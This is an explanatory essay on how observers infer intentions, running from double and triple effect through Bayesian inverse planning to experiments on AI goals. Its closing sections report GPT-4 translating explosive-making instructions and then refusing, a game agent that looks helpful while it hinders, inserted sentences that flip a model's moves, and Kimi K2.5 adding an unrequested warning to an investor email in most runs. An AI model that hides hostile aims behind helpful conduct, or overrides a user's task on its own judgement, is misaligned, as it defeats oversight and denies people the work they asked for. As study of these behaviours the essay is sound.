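The tests, like the comparison of effects at the start of the method, depend on which options are listed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Daniel, a philanthropist who cares equally about schools and clinics. One programme would support five schools and four clinics, and the other two schools and five clinics. He values each school or clinic at 1 and running either programme at −1. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8 to him, over the second, which is worth 6.

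If we compare his choice with the other programme, he seems to intend only the schools. With five schools guaranteed, the other programme would be worth 9, so he would switch. With four clinics guaranteed, it would be worth only 5, so he would not. But if we compare his choice with doing nothing, he intends both, since doing nothing would be as good as his choice only if the schools and clinics were both guaranteed. As with the landlord's alternatives, we ask a different question in each comparison.

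The result also depends on how we divide up the effects. Suppose a student assigns a value of 10 to good grades, 10 to the job they will get her, and −1 to studying itself. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she could stop studying, so the grades pass the guarantee test. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study, because studying would give her 19 and not studying only 10. The job therefore fails the test, yet she is obviously studying partly to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by listing her sense of accomplishment separately from the grades that produce it. The accomplishment and the job then form a smallest set that passes the test, so she intends both.

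Their solution is reasonable, but it requires someone to notice the odd result and know which effect to divide. The tests are therefore better for checking a careful account of the agent's reasons than for producing one automatically.

### Having a reason and acting on it

The formal definitions also assume that agents act on everything they value. Duff distinguishes having a reason to do something from doing it for that reason. Suppose that, for his lecturer, either enjoying Pat's distress or marking fairly would be enough on its own to make failing her worthwhile. By the rule for two benefits, the lecturer intends both the distress and the fair mark. But the lecturer may have known that the enjoyment was no excuse for a bad grade, put it aside, and marked the essay on its merits.

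Duff goes further and says that someone may see a desire to hurt Pat as a wicked desire to get rid of, not as a reason to act. If so, we can't work out what the lecturer intended from a list of what the lecturer would like. We need to know which considerations the lecturer treated as reasons. One way is to check how the lecturer graded equally bad essays by students who hadn't been annoying.

The pilots raise the same problem. In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci asks why only one pilot sets out to kill the children if both have the same beliefs about what would weaken the enemy. If they also have the same values, the removal and guarantee tests must give the same answer for both, and only Bratman's roles might distinguish them.

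### Kamm's third kind of effect

The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that we sometimes act because of an effect without aiming at it. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she imagines a host who wants to give a party so that she and her friends can have fun. The host wouldn't give it if she had to clean up alone afterwards, but she expects her friends to feel indebted and help. She gives the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

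The guests' indebtedness removes an objection to having a party, but it gives the host no reason to have one. Kamm calls her view the doctrine of *triple effect* because it adds effects like this to the ones we aim at and the ones we merely foresee.

The two tests give different results for the party. Suppose the fun is worth 10 to the host and cleaning up alone is worth −15. Without the indebtedness, the party would be worth −5 and she would cancel it, so the removal test counts the indebtedness as intended. If her friends were going to feel indebted whether or not she gave a party, staying in would still be worth nothing to her, so she would still give the party. The guarantee test therefore counts the indebtedness as not intended, which is Kamm's view.

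Bell could be in the same position. Suppose the two tenants are quarrelsome and would sue him if they stayed in cold flats, costing him £4,000. He expects them to leave, so January is still worth £3,000 to him. If they weren't going to leave, it would be worth −£1,000 and he would wait. Even so, a guarantee that they would leave in June would not make him wait until then, because he would still have an old boiler all winter. Evidence that a landlord wouldn't have acted unless his tenants left, such as a letter in which he says so, is therefore not enough to show that he wanted to make them leave.

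The guarantee test can also fail to identify ordinary means as intended if the list of options is incomplete. A burglar cuts an alarm wire before breaking into a house. If the only other option listed is staying at home, a guarantee that the alarm will be silent doesn't make that option any better, so the test implies that he didn't intend to silence the alarm. The list should also include breaking in without cutting the wire, which would be just as good if the alarm were certain to be silent. The test then correctly implies that he intended to silence it. Ward and colleagues rely on options like this when they say that an agent could skip any step whose result was guaranteed.

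Kamm's host took no separate step to make her friends feel indebted, so there is no step she could have skipped. If she had made a speech about how much the party cost, we could ask whether she would still have made it if her friends were certain to be grateful without it.

Kamm applies the same idea to the trolley on the loop, which will come back round and kill five people unless it hits a man on the way. She thinks someone may divert it because it will hit him, without intending to hit him. Diverting the trolley deals with the original danger to the five, and the collision only prevents the new danger that the loop creates. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the agent does intend the collision, but in their equations hitting the man stops the trolley wherever it is. If the equations also require the trolley to have gone round the loop first, guaranteeing the collision saves the five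 only if somebody pulls the lever. The guarantee test then gives Kamm's answer here too.

The party is a more convincing example than the loop. The host gets what she wants from the party itself, but diverting the trolley saves the five only if it hits the man. Someone who diverts it is counting on the collision, which we would normally call a means of saving them.

### The closeness objection

So far we have taken it for granted that the terror bomber intends to kill people. In *Morality and Consequences* (1981), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that he may not. The argument goes like this:

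1. An agent intends an effect only if it is an end or a means.
2. The terror bomber's end is victory. His means is to make the enemy believe that many civilians have died.
3. The enemy would believe this if the civilians only seemed dead until the war was over.
4. Their actual deaths are therefore neither his end nor his means.
5. So he doesn't intend their deaths.

The guarantee test seems to confirm that the terror bomber intends only that the civilians seem dead. He would have no reason to bomb them if they were going to seem dead anyway, but he would still have a reason if they were going to die without anyone noticing. On this account, he foresees their deaths as a side effect, just as the tactical bomber does.

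Philippa Foot had noticed the problem in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). In her example, a group is trying to leave a flooding cave when the man in front gets stuck in the exit, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they intend only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him, because the explosion and the death are too close for anyone to intend only one of them. But she recognised that we would need some way to tell when two events are too close to separate like this.

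Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the worry that an agent who seems to intend a bad effect may intend only a neutral effect closely connected to it, and merely foresee the bad one. Galvão (2021), in *Doutrina do Duplo Efeito*, treats this as a challenge to explain the distinction between intention and foresight at all. Rowe could likewise say that he only wanted two vacant flats, and that two people losing their homes was a side effect.

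The formal tests don't settle the matter, because their results depend on which effects we list. Someone who diverts the trolley onto the loop intends only the collision if we list it separately from the man's death. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if the list mentions only the death, and the death stops the trolley, the agent intends the death.

### Replies to the closeness objection

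One reply is that some effects are inseparable from the intended act. Duff imagines someone who beheads Pat to test a new guillotine and claims that her death was a side effect. If beheading a person entails killing them, anyone who intends to behead Pat intends to kill her. Similarly, hiding a corpse means preventing its burial, because the attempt to hide it has failed if people bury it. But you can drink whisky without intending to get a hangover, however certain you are of getting one, because you will have succeeded in drinking the whisky even if you wake up feeling well.

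Duff admits he is uncertain about this. Philosophers can argue about whether beheading logically entails death, but hardly anyone doubts that the guillotine's owner intended to kill. The connection between blowing up an aircraft in flight and killing its passengers is surely not logical. Duff suggests that the bomber's target includes everything in the aircraft, and perhaps that two effects are inseparable if one can't possibly occur without the other. But people can seem dead without being dead, so this doesn't answer Bennett.

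Inseparability can also depend on the meaning of a word. During the Second World War, a man named Steane made radio broadcasts for the Germans after they threatened his family, and an English court convicted him of acting with intent to assist the enemy. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction because he might only have wanted to save his wife and children. If assisting the enemy means making their success more likely, he could say he didn't intend it, since he would have broadcast just as willingly if he had thought it would harm the German war effort. But if it means doing what they asked him to do for their benefit, he intended to assist them, because he intended to broadcast. Duff thinks the choice between these meanings has to depend on what the law ought to forbid.

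FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, responds to the charge that people apply the distinction arbitrarily. He asks whether what the agent intends causes the harm or constitutes it. Blowing the man in the cave to pieces constitutes his death in the circumstances, rather than setting off a process that later leads to it. The terror bomber intends to blast people with explosives, because that is how he plans to make them seem dead, and blasting them in this way constitutes killing them. Destroying a munitions factory causes deaths nearby but doesn't constitute them.

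This fits most people's judgements about these cases, and it doesn't need a logical connection. But it requires us to distinguish causing from constituting, which is sometimes as hard as the original problem. If the trolley kills the man on the loop instantly, the collision may constitute his death, whereas if he dies in hospital a week later, the collision seems only to have caused his death. Yet the person who pulled the lever may have had the same plan in both cases.

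In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because involving them serves the agent's purpose, and whether they are harmed as a result. If so, the agent harms them through what Quinn calls *direct agency*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the harm doesn't have to be useful or have an especially close causal connection with whatever is useful. Quinn therefore doesn't have to show that the terror bomber intends the deaths. The terror bomber needs the civilians to be in the explosion, whether or not he needs them to die, while the tactical bomber would be just as happy if they weren't there.

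Quinn's distinction also distinguishes the two landlords. Rowe's plan works by making his tenants uncomfortable, so if one of them becomes ill from the cold, he has harmed her through direct agency, even though her illness didn't help him. Bell's plan doesn't involve the tenants. Quinn thinks actions like Rowe's are harder to justify because they treat people as available for the agent's purposes.

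This may well be the best of the replies at explaining what is wrong with terror bombing. But an observer investigating the bomber's aims wants to know whether he intended to kill anyone, and Quinn can leave that open.

Others accept that the agent doesn't intend the death. In *"Direct" and "Indirect"* (2001), John Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle discuss a surgeon who crushes a baby's skull during an obstructed labour because both mother and baby would otherwise die. They argue that the surgeon intends to make the skull smaller so the baby can come out, not to kill. They don't conclude that this makes the operation right, since an agent can also be to blame for accepting a side effect.

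This view is consistent and follows directly from the definition of a means. But it makes "he didn't intend to kill her" a much weaker defence than it sounds, since the man with the guillotine can say the same. Anyone who accepts this view needs another reason to condemn him, such as the rule that knowingly causing certain death is enough for murder.

The strict view is less troubling for someone trying to work out an agent's aims than for a moralist or a judge. The terror bomber would be satisfied if the civilians only seemed dead, and this could matter if he ever had a way to fake their deaths, but normally he has none. He works out how to kill them, chooses bombs that will kill them and checks afterwards whether they are dead. Killing them plays all three of Bratman's roles, and he has probably never thought of their only seeming dead as a separate possibility.

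It therefore makes sense to divide the effects as the agent did when making the plan. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly say that a list which doesn't separate the collision from the death suits an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. An observer can look for evidence that the agent made the distinction. If Rowe helped his two tenants find other flats before he booked the fitters, he distinguished emptying the flats from making people homeless. If he first mentioned the difference when the neighbour accused him, we have no reason to think it was part of his plan.

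## Weighing the remaining aims by probability

We could tell Rowe from Bell because we had stipulated what each of them valued. Someone watching a real landlord doesn't know what he values, and can only estimate how probable each account of him is and revise the estimate as more evidence comes in.

### Inverse planning

Like inverse reinforcement learning, inverse planning works back from what somebody did to the aim. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people do this roughly as Bayes' rule requires:

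P(aim | action, situation) ∝ P(action | aim, situation) × P(aim | situation)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the *prior*, is how probable the aim was before anyone saw the action. The term before it, the *likelihood*, is how probable the action is for someone with that aim. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate aim, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. An aim that would explain the action perfectly can still be improbable if hardly anybody has it.

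To work out the likelihood, the observer needs some theory of how people act on their aims. Baker and colleagues assume that agents usually choose the best option but sometimes choose a worse one, and that the worse it is, the less often they choose it:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*(*a*))

Here *V*(*a*) is the value of option *a* to someone with the aim in question, and *β* measures how reliably that person picks the best option. If *β* is 0, the choice is random.

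In the earlier example, January was worth 3 thousand pounds to both Rowe and Bell. It would have been worth −2 thousand to a third landlord who cared about neither the rents nor a breakdown, and June was worth 0 to everyone. If *β* is 1, Rowe and Bell would each choose January 95% of the time, and the third landlord 12% of the time. If *β* is 0.1, the figures are 57% and 45%. So we learn a lot from a careful landlord's choice of January and very little from a careless one's. The choice doesn't help us separate Rowe from Bell, because both were equally likely to make it, so we need the prior or some other piece of behaviour to do that.

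Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched dots move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. The participants took account of what a dot could have done as well as what it did. They thought a dot that went round a wall was less likely to be heading for goal B if the wall had a gap, because the gap was a shortcut to B.

The most successful version of the model allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally, and its predictions correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was only slightly better than the 0.96 achieved by a crude rule that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards. The two differed mainly when the dot's latest steps were ambiguous. In those cases people used the earlier part of the path, as the model predicted. Both figures measure how well a model predicts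 people's guesses, not whether the guesses are right.

### The landlord's odds

Suppose that before any of this happened, the odds that a landlord like ours would be trying to get his tenants out were 1 to 9. Suppose too that landlords who are trying to do this are three times as likely to book the work for January as landlords who aren't. To update the odds, we multiply them by three:

1/9 × 3 = 1/3

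Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. Then the fitters offer to lend the tenants heaters free of charge and to pay for the electricity, and the landlord refuses. If a refusal is eight times as likely from a landlord who wants his tenants gone, the odds become

1/3 × 8 = 8/3

which is about 73%.

Suppose there are 1,000 landlords, and 100 of them are trying to get their tenants out. Of those 100, 60 choose January. Of the other 900, 180 choose January. When offered heaters, 48 of the 60 refuse, and so do 18 of the 180. So 66 landlords did what ours did, and 48 of them were trying to get their tenants out.

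Now suppose the prior odds were 1 to 99. With the same evidence and the same two ratios, the odds end up at 24 to 99, or a probability of about 20%. The neighbour's accusation has gone from probable to improbable only because the prior changed, and nobody could have learned the prior by studying this boiler. Since behaviour alone can't identify a goal, some prior has to come from elsewhere.

A good prior is hard to find. Tribunal records would miss every landlord who got away with it. We could look only at landlords whose tenants pay well below market rent. Those landlords have more reason to want a vacancy, so the prior would probably go up. But we couldn't then count the low rents as evidence, because we would already have used them to choose the prior.

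The second ratio has to compare landlords who have already chosen January. If our landlord had also refused a loan of blankets, we shouldn't multiply by another eight, because a man who dislikes owing his fitters favours would refuse both offers.

Timing matters too, as it did with the tenant's letter. The landlord refused the heaters after booking the job, so he may have booked it because of the boiler and only later noticed that the cold might suit him. If so, the 73% is too high as an answer to the neighbour's question.

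People seem to allow for goals changing. In Baker and colleagues' second experiment, another group of 16 saw a dot's whole path and then judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. Their judgements correlated at 0.95 with the model that let goals change, but at only 0.57 with a model that had a single fixed goal.

### The 2015 trolley study

The dots in the mazes had goals but no significant side effects. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues extended the approach to cases with both by combining it with the removal test. They recruited 100 people online to read about a man called Hank, who diverts a runaway trolley from the main track to a side track. Each track had one, two or five strangers on it, or Hank's brother. At least one track always had a single person on it, which gave 11 arrangements.

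For each arrangement, participants answered yes or no to whether Hank threw the switch "in order to kill" whoever was on the side track, and whether he did so "in order to not kill" whoever was on the main track. They also said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible. When Hank's brother was involved, they used a slider to indicate whether Hank thought all lives should count equally or only loved ones should matter.

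In every arrangement, participants were more likely to say that he acted to save people than that he acted to kill them, even when he saved one stranger and killed five. They were most likely to infer an intention to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. If he killed his brother, they inferred that he valued everyone equally.

The model works much as we did with the 1,000 landlords. A program invents many Hanks with different desires, works out what each would do, and discards those who would leave the switch alone. The proportion of the remaining Hanks who intend the deaths is the model's probability that Hank intended them. Overall, the model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.97. The model had five adjustable numbers, and a version with three did almost as well, at 0.95.

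One of those numbers was the prior probability that Hank simply wanted to kill as many people as possible, which was 10% in the full model. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose this value to fit the participants' answers, so at most it describes what the participants assumed, not how many people are actually like that. But it does suggest that people presume good intentions in such stories because they think few people want strangers dead.

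### Newer models

Recent work has concentrated on how people weigh competing explanations. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran six experiments in which 1,554 participants read stories about everyday situations, most of them involving food. Participants inferred that two people who took bites from the same burrito were close, but less strongly if both badly wanted the burrito or if fetching a knife would have been a nuisance. A model that combined closeness, appetite and effort matched their judgements with correlations of about 0.99. A simpler model that treated sharing as a direct sign of closeness did not capture the effects of appetite and effort.

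The landlord's refusal of the heaters can be treated the same way. If the wiring in the flats is so old that several heaters would blow the fuses, an innocent landlord might well refuse them too. The ratio might then be two instead of eight, and the probability would be 40% instead of 73%.

In most earlier experiments, the researchers listed what the agent could have done. In the burrito study, a language model wrote the list, and a second step rated each alternative for effort and awkwardness. *AutoToM* (2025) automates more of the work, with software that proposes which beliefs and goals to consider and then adjusts its proposal. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build something without being told the design. A language model predicts what the person would do under each possible design, and the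 robot compares the predictions with what the person does.

Asking a language model for the answer directly has worked less reliably. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) gave several models part or all of a sequence of actions from a planning puzzle, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels, and a list of possible goals. Each puzzle has a true goal, so the test measures accuracy and not just agreement with other observers. OpenAI's GPT-4o included the true goal among its top choices 44% of the time when given a tenth of the actions and 45% when given all of them. The later GPT-5.4 improved from 47% to 79%, and a conventional program that counts the necessary steps towards each goal improved from 45% to 99%.

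GPT-4o makes the opposite mistake to the neighbour's. It errs like a friend who has known the landlord for twenty years and won't count the refused heaters as evidence against him, however many there are.

Weighing the remaining aims is harder if the agent knows that someone is watching. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, used a game in which a red player tries to reach a star in time and a blue player can move boxes into or out of the way. With a simple blue player, their model's inferences about whether blue meant to help or hinder correlated with people's at 0.93. They also built a more sophisticated blue player, which can try to look helpful while it hinders. A landlord like that would accept the heaters and find another way to make his tenants uncomfortable, so his acceptance would be weaker evidence that he didn't intend their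 discomfort.

### "Who benefits?"

In 80 BC, while defending a man accused of murder, Cicero recalled a respected judge who always asked *cui bono*, or who stood to gain. Asking this is a sensible way to find candidates but a poor way to choose between them, because it favours the aim that would best explain the event without accounting for how rarely people act on such aims.

It also ignores how many people gain from events they did not cause. Suppose a town has six bakeries and one burns down. The other five all sell more bread. If rivals start 1% of bakery fires, each of the five has, on average, a 0.2% chance of having started this one. Their extra sales don't raise that figure, because they would also have sold more bread after an accident. The gain explains only why we would suspect a rival baker before someone who gained nothing from the fire.

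The question can also have more than one answer. PsyPost's *It's not social media* recounts that after a gunman wounded Donald Trump in July 2024, some people claimed Democratic operatives were behind the shooting and others claimed it was staged for Trump's political benefit. Amighetti (2025) studied belief in the same two theories. The Democrats might have gained from Trump's death, and Trump might have gained from surviving, so someone could pick either culprit by choosing which outcome to consider.

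It is also easy to be unfair to suspicious people. In *The Popularity of Conspiracy Theories of Presidential Assassination* (1979), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques examined the common view that people believe in conspiracies because they irrationally want big events to have big causes. Participants who read invented headlines about a man shooting at a president thought a conspiracy more likely if the president died than if the shot missed. But they also thought conspirators were more likely than a lone gunman to succeed, and if that is true, success is evidence of a conspiracy.

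Suppose groups are behind 10% of assassination attempts and succeed 40% of the time, while lone gunmen are behind the rest and succeed 20% of the time. The probability of a conspiracy is then 18% after a successful attempt and 8% after a failed one. So it is reasonable to suspect a conspiracy more when the president dies, but a lone gunman is still much more likely.

Leman and Cinnirella later found the same pattern among 64 people who read about an attack on a fictional president. Their result fits both explanations. If people became still more suspicious on learning that the president's death had started a war, conspirators' competence couldn't explain the increase, because the gunman would have been equally successful whether or not a war followed.

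The prior matters here as much as it did for the landlord. Aaronson, in *Twenty Reasons to Believe Oswald Acted Alone*, notes that the killers of Lincoln, Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Yitzhak Rabin, among others, seem to have acted alone or in very small groups. On the other side, *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition* cites an FBI operation that became public only because activists stole files from a bureau office. Anyone who thinks such secrets are common will also distrust the official findings that Aaronson's list depends on. Poth and Dolega argue that starting assumptions like these help explain why contrary evidence often fails to persuade people who believe in conspiracies.

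Two people who agree about the prior may still disagree about what a fact shows. Lee Harvey Oswald had a job in the building overlooking Kennedy's route before anyone chose the route. A correspondent asked the statistician Andrew Gelman whether this counted against a conspiracy. Gelman (2013), in *Oswald evidence*, replied that it should shift the probability a bit, but that the size and even the direction of the shift depend on the model. The timing counts heavily against the theory that plotters got Oswald the job so that he could shoot the president, but not against the theory that they looked for someone who already worked along the route.

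### Mistakes, habits and mixed aims

Leaving an explanation off the list gives it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, acknowledge this limit in their model, which infers where simulated pedestrians are going. It assumes that there are 24 possible destinations, that each walk has only one of them as its goal, and that people take nearly the shortest path. The model would therefore infer one of the 24 destinations even for someone who was just out for a stroll.

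Observers often overlook the possibility of a mistake. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, add three kinds of mistake to the standard model. People may confuse their goal with a similar one, plan badly, or slip when carrying out a good plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) concentrates on bad planning. Its agents plan only a limited distance ahead before they act, so the model can infer a goal even from a route that doubles back or ends in failure. The landlord may have planned badly too. If he misread the quotation and thought January would cost the same as June, the £3,000 no longer shows he had a strong reason for choosing January.

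People also underestimate habit. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 people a map on which someone went home from work by the shortest route, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the person would take the shortcut, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. In an earlier study that the paper cites, however, most participants who had repeated a route through a virtual maze nine times then missed half the shortcuts.

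When the participants learned that the person had ignored the shortcut, about half attributed this to habit or routine. So people know about habits but tend to think of them only after a prediction has failed. It would be worth finding out whether the landlord always has his building work done in January.

The last omission is the landlord who had both the rents and the boiler in mind. An observer who makes the two aims compete for a single 100% has ruled him out. To avoid this, we can divide the same 1,000 landlords into four groups that don't overlap:

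| What he was trying to do | Landlords | Choose January | Also refuse the heaters | Share of those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the tenants out | 60 | 30 | 24 | 36% |
| Get the tenants out and avoid a breakdown | 40 | 30 | 24 | 36% |
| Avoid a breakdown | 300 | 150 | 15 | 23% |
| Neither (habit, a mistake or some other reason) | 600 | 30 | 3 | 5% |

The first two rows add up to the neighbour's 73%, as before. The second and third add up to a 59% chance that the landlord was trying to avoid a breakdown. On these numbers, the neighbour and the friends are each more likely to be right than wrong. Evidence that the boiler was failing would strengthen the friends' case but wouldn't by itself clear the landlord, because it fits the second row as well as the third.

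## Testing an aim by changing the circumstances

The landlord's odds were based on invented numbers. To get real ones, we could change one effect of replacing a boiler in January and see which landlords still do it. If the council banned landlords from raising the rent between tenants, those who had been using the cold to get rid of low-paying tenants would no longer have a reason to choose January, but those who feared a breakdown still would.

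### Why a complete list of effects is not enough

Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, gives the general argument for experiments like this. A person who puts a coin in a coffee machine gets a coffee, becomes one coin poorer, and uses up some water and electricity. We can learn by watching that the coin causes all of these effects, but because they all happen every time, we can't learn which of them the person wanted. Someone could therefore know every effect of an action and still not know which ones the agent intended, which Compagno calls the "fundamental problem" of inferring purposes.

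We can get around this problem by removing an effect and seeing whether people still act the same way. People would probably still use the machine if it stopped wasting water, but they wouldn't if it stopped producing coffee. This applies the removal test to real behaviour instead of a diagram of the agent's values.

Compagno's experiment seems to run backwards. To find out whether sport leads to medals, an ordinary experimenter would stop some people practising and see whether they won fewer. Compagno would stop some people winning medals and see whether they practised less. Medals don't cause the training that wins them, but people who train to win medals would train less if they couldn't win any, just as people leave the stove off when they have no water to boil.

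People change their behaviour because of the effect they expect before they act, so the experiment works only if they know that the circumstances have changed. A cook who hasn't noticed that the kettle is empty will switch it on as usual.

### Three effects that can be mistaken for the aim

Compagno's main example is sport. In a simple model, practising sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer. Practising also wins them medals. Suppose we guess that people practise in order to be fit.

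They might want to live longer, and care about fitness only because it leads to a longer life. A longer life is a *further effect*, which results from the one we guessed. Or they might want to lose weight and not care whether they become fit. Weight loss is a *mediating effect*, on the way to the one we guessed. Or they might want medals, which are a *parallel effect* because they don't depend on fitness in this model.

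The next table shows what we could learn by blocking some of these effects:

| What we block | How | If people carry on | If people stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medals | Ban them from competitions | They have enough reason without medals | Medals were at least part of the reason |
| A longer life | Make them smoke | They have enough reason without a longer life | A longer life was at least part of the reason |
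| Fitness, and so a longer life | Put them on a diet without protein | They have enough reason without either, such as losing weight | Fitness or a longer life was at least part of the reason |

We can't block weight loss by itself, because people who don't lose weight won't get fit either. Compagno therefore blocks only fitness.

Compagno says that if people then stop practising, this proves fitness was the aim. But the diet also takes away the longer life, so we need the result for smoking too. If people keep practising when they have to smoke but stop when they go on the diet, fitness is the better explanation.

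Two of these experiments would be unethical, and they would also change too much. Smokers get out of breath, so they might give up sport because it had become unpleasant. Athletes who ate no protein would probably win fewer medals. The competition ban changes less, although it also takes away the trips and the team-mates.

An agent who carries on after we block an outcome may still have intended it, because they may have had another aim too. Like the man who wanted both Rufus and Sibella dead, people who want both medals and fitness may carry on when we block either one, so we should also try blocking both.

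The neighbour's guess about the landlord could be wrong in the same three ways. If the neighbour thinks the landlord wanted the two tenants to leave, the higher rents are a further effect, the cold is a mediating effect and the safer boiler is a parallel effect. The council's rule would take away the higher rents. To find out whether a landlord wanted his tenants cold out of spite, we could look at landlords whose tenants can't leave before the summer. A landlord who still replaces the boiler in January isn't doing it to get them out, though he may be worried about a breakdown rather than spiteful.

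### When nobody can run the experiment

For cases without an experiment, Compagno suggests comparing people who enter competitions with people who don't. The comparison has to treat practising as a choice and allow for anything that affects both how much people practise and whether they win. Young people, for example, may both practise more and win more, so we should compare people of the same age.

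That isn't enough, because people decide for themselves whether to enter. People who love running probably train more and enter more races, so entrants would train more even if nobody cared about medals. We need people who lost the chance to compete for a reason unrelated to how keen they were.

Suppose two towns each have 100 runners, 80 of whom train every week. One town's league closes because its sponsor goes bankrupt, and the number who train falls to 60. In the other town the league survives, but the weather is bad and the number falls to 75. We would expect the first town's number to have fallen to about 75 even without the closure, so about 15 of its runners seem to have needed the competitions, though the comparison doesn't show which ones.

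A study of the council's rule would have the same limit. If January boiler replacements fell by a third and nothing else had changed, the neighbour would have a much better prior than the one we invented, but he would still need other evidence about this landlord.

### The 2024 tests on machines

Computer programs are easier to experiment on, because we can often rerun one with a single thing changed. Ward and colleagues did this with a behavioural version of the guarantee test. They made sure that an effect would happen whatever the program did, and if the program then acted differently, they counted the effect as intended.

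This test doesn't require knowing the program's goals. Ward and colleagues proved that it gives the same answer as a calculation from those goals, on two conditions. The program must always make the best choice for its goals, however the circumstances change, and it must switch as soon as another option becomes just as good.

One of their examples is a program that other researchers had trained to play the video game CoinRun, in which the player dodges enemies to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the end also meant getting the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program ignored it and ran to the end, even when the coin was directly in front of it.

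Ward and colleagues conclude that this program didn't intend to get the coin. A second program, trained with coins in many different places, went to the coin wherever it was, so they conclude that it did intend to get it. Strictly, the first result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for running to the end. To rule out the coin as one of several reasons, they would have had to test every combination of effects, which wasn't practical.

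Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 said yes, as long as the user wasn't allergic. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

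A program could also pass the test merely by having learned two pieces of advice from medical websites, one for people who have called an ambulance and one for people who haven't, so that reading, though natural, is not the only one.

### When the added sentence changes more than the effect

In another of their examples, the test gives a result that is hard to believe. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user repeated the request but added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused.

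GPT-4 behaved differently once the user was guaranteed to know how to make explosives. Under this test, that implies GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user how to make them.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. The added sentence may have changed what GPT-4 believed, if it hadn't connected the text with explosives until the user named one, much as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or the sentence may have changed GPT-4's priorities, if it recognised the instructions both times but gave more weight to avoiding harm once the user had mentioned C-4.

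They suggest that the test may be right after all if the second explanation is correct. But if the sentence changed GPT-4's priorities, the refusal reflects the new priorities and is little evidence of why GPT-4 had translated the text before. Under either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee an effect.

One could check by adding a sentence that mentions C-4 without guaranteeing anything, such as "I have no idea how to make C-4". If GPT-4 still refused, the mention of the explosive would explain the refusal.

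Models much newer than GPT-4 can also react strongly to a single sentence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model while it was working out its next move on a grid and inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that a different move was correct. Even when the model had been at least 95% likely to make its original move, it switched 62.5% of the time. When it had been less than 70% likely, it always switched. A sentence in the model's own reasoning may have more influence than a user's remark.

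Experiments on people have the same difficulty. If the council writes to landlords about its new rule, the letter also reminds them that the council is taking an interest in how they treat tenants. Some may stop replacing boilers in January for that reason alone.

### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should study AI agents as behavioural scientists study animals and people, by changing the agents' surroundings and observing what they do. But we can usually guess what an animal is after. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. We are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so a given behaviour has many more possible explanations.

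In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, find its way across a grid to a goal. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model picked up the key it needed in every run. When they removed the door, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs, so it had mostly picked up the key as a means of opening the door.

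The remaining 17% are interesting because the key was now useless. Three quarters of the model's wrong moves in this version also took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only one of these runs might easily conclude that the model was collecting keys.

They also used the model's internal activity to estimate its map of where everything was. On average, about 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if that estimated map had been accurate. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there were only four possible moves and the estimates were rough. But the model was probably heading for the goal more often than its route suggested.

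*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking inside a model has conceptual problems of its own, and that goals may be easier to study by simulating how goal-directed behaviour emerges.

#### The funding email

In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson make the most detailed attempt to separate a model's motives. They asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model, to improve an email asking investors for money. Among the company's documents, the model found a legal review showing that the main customer used the product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning to the email.

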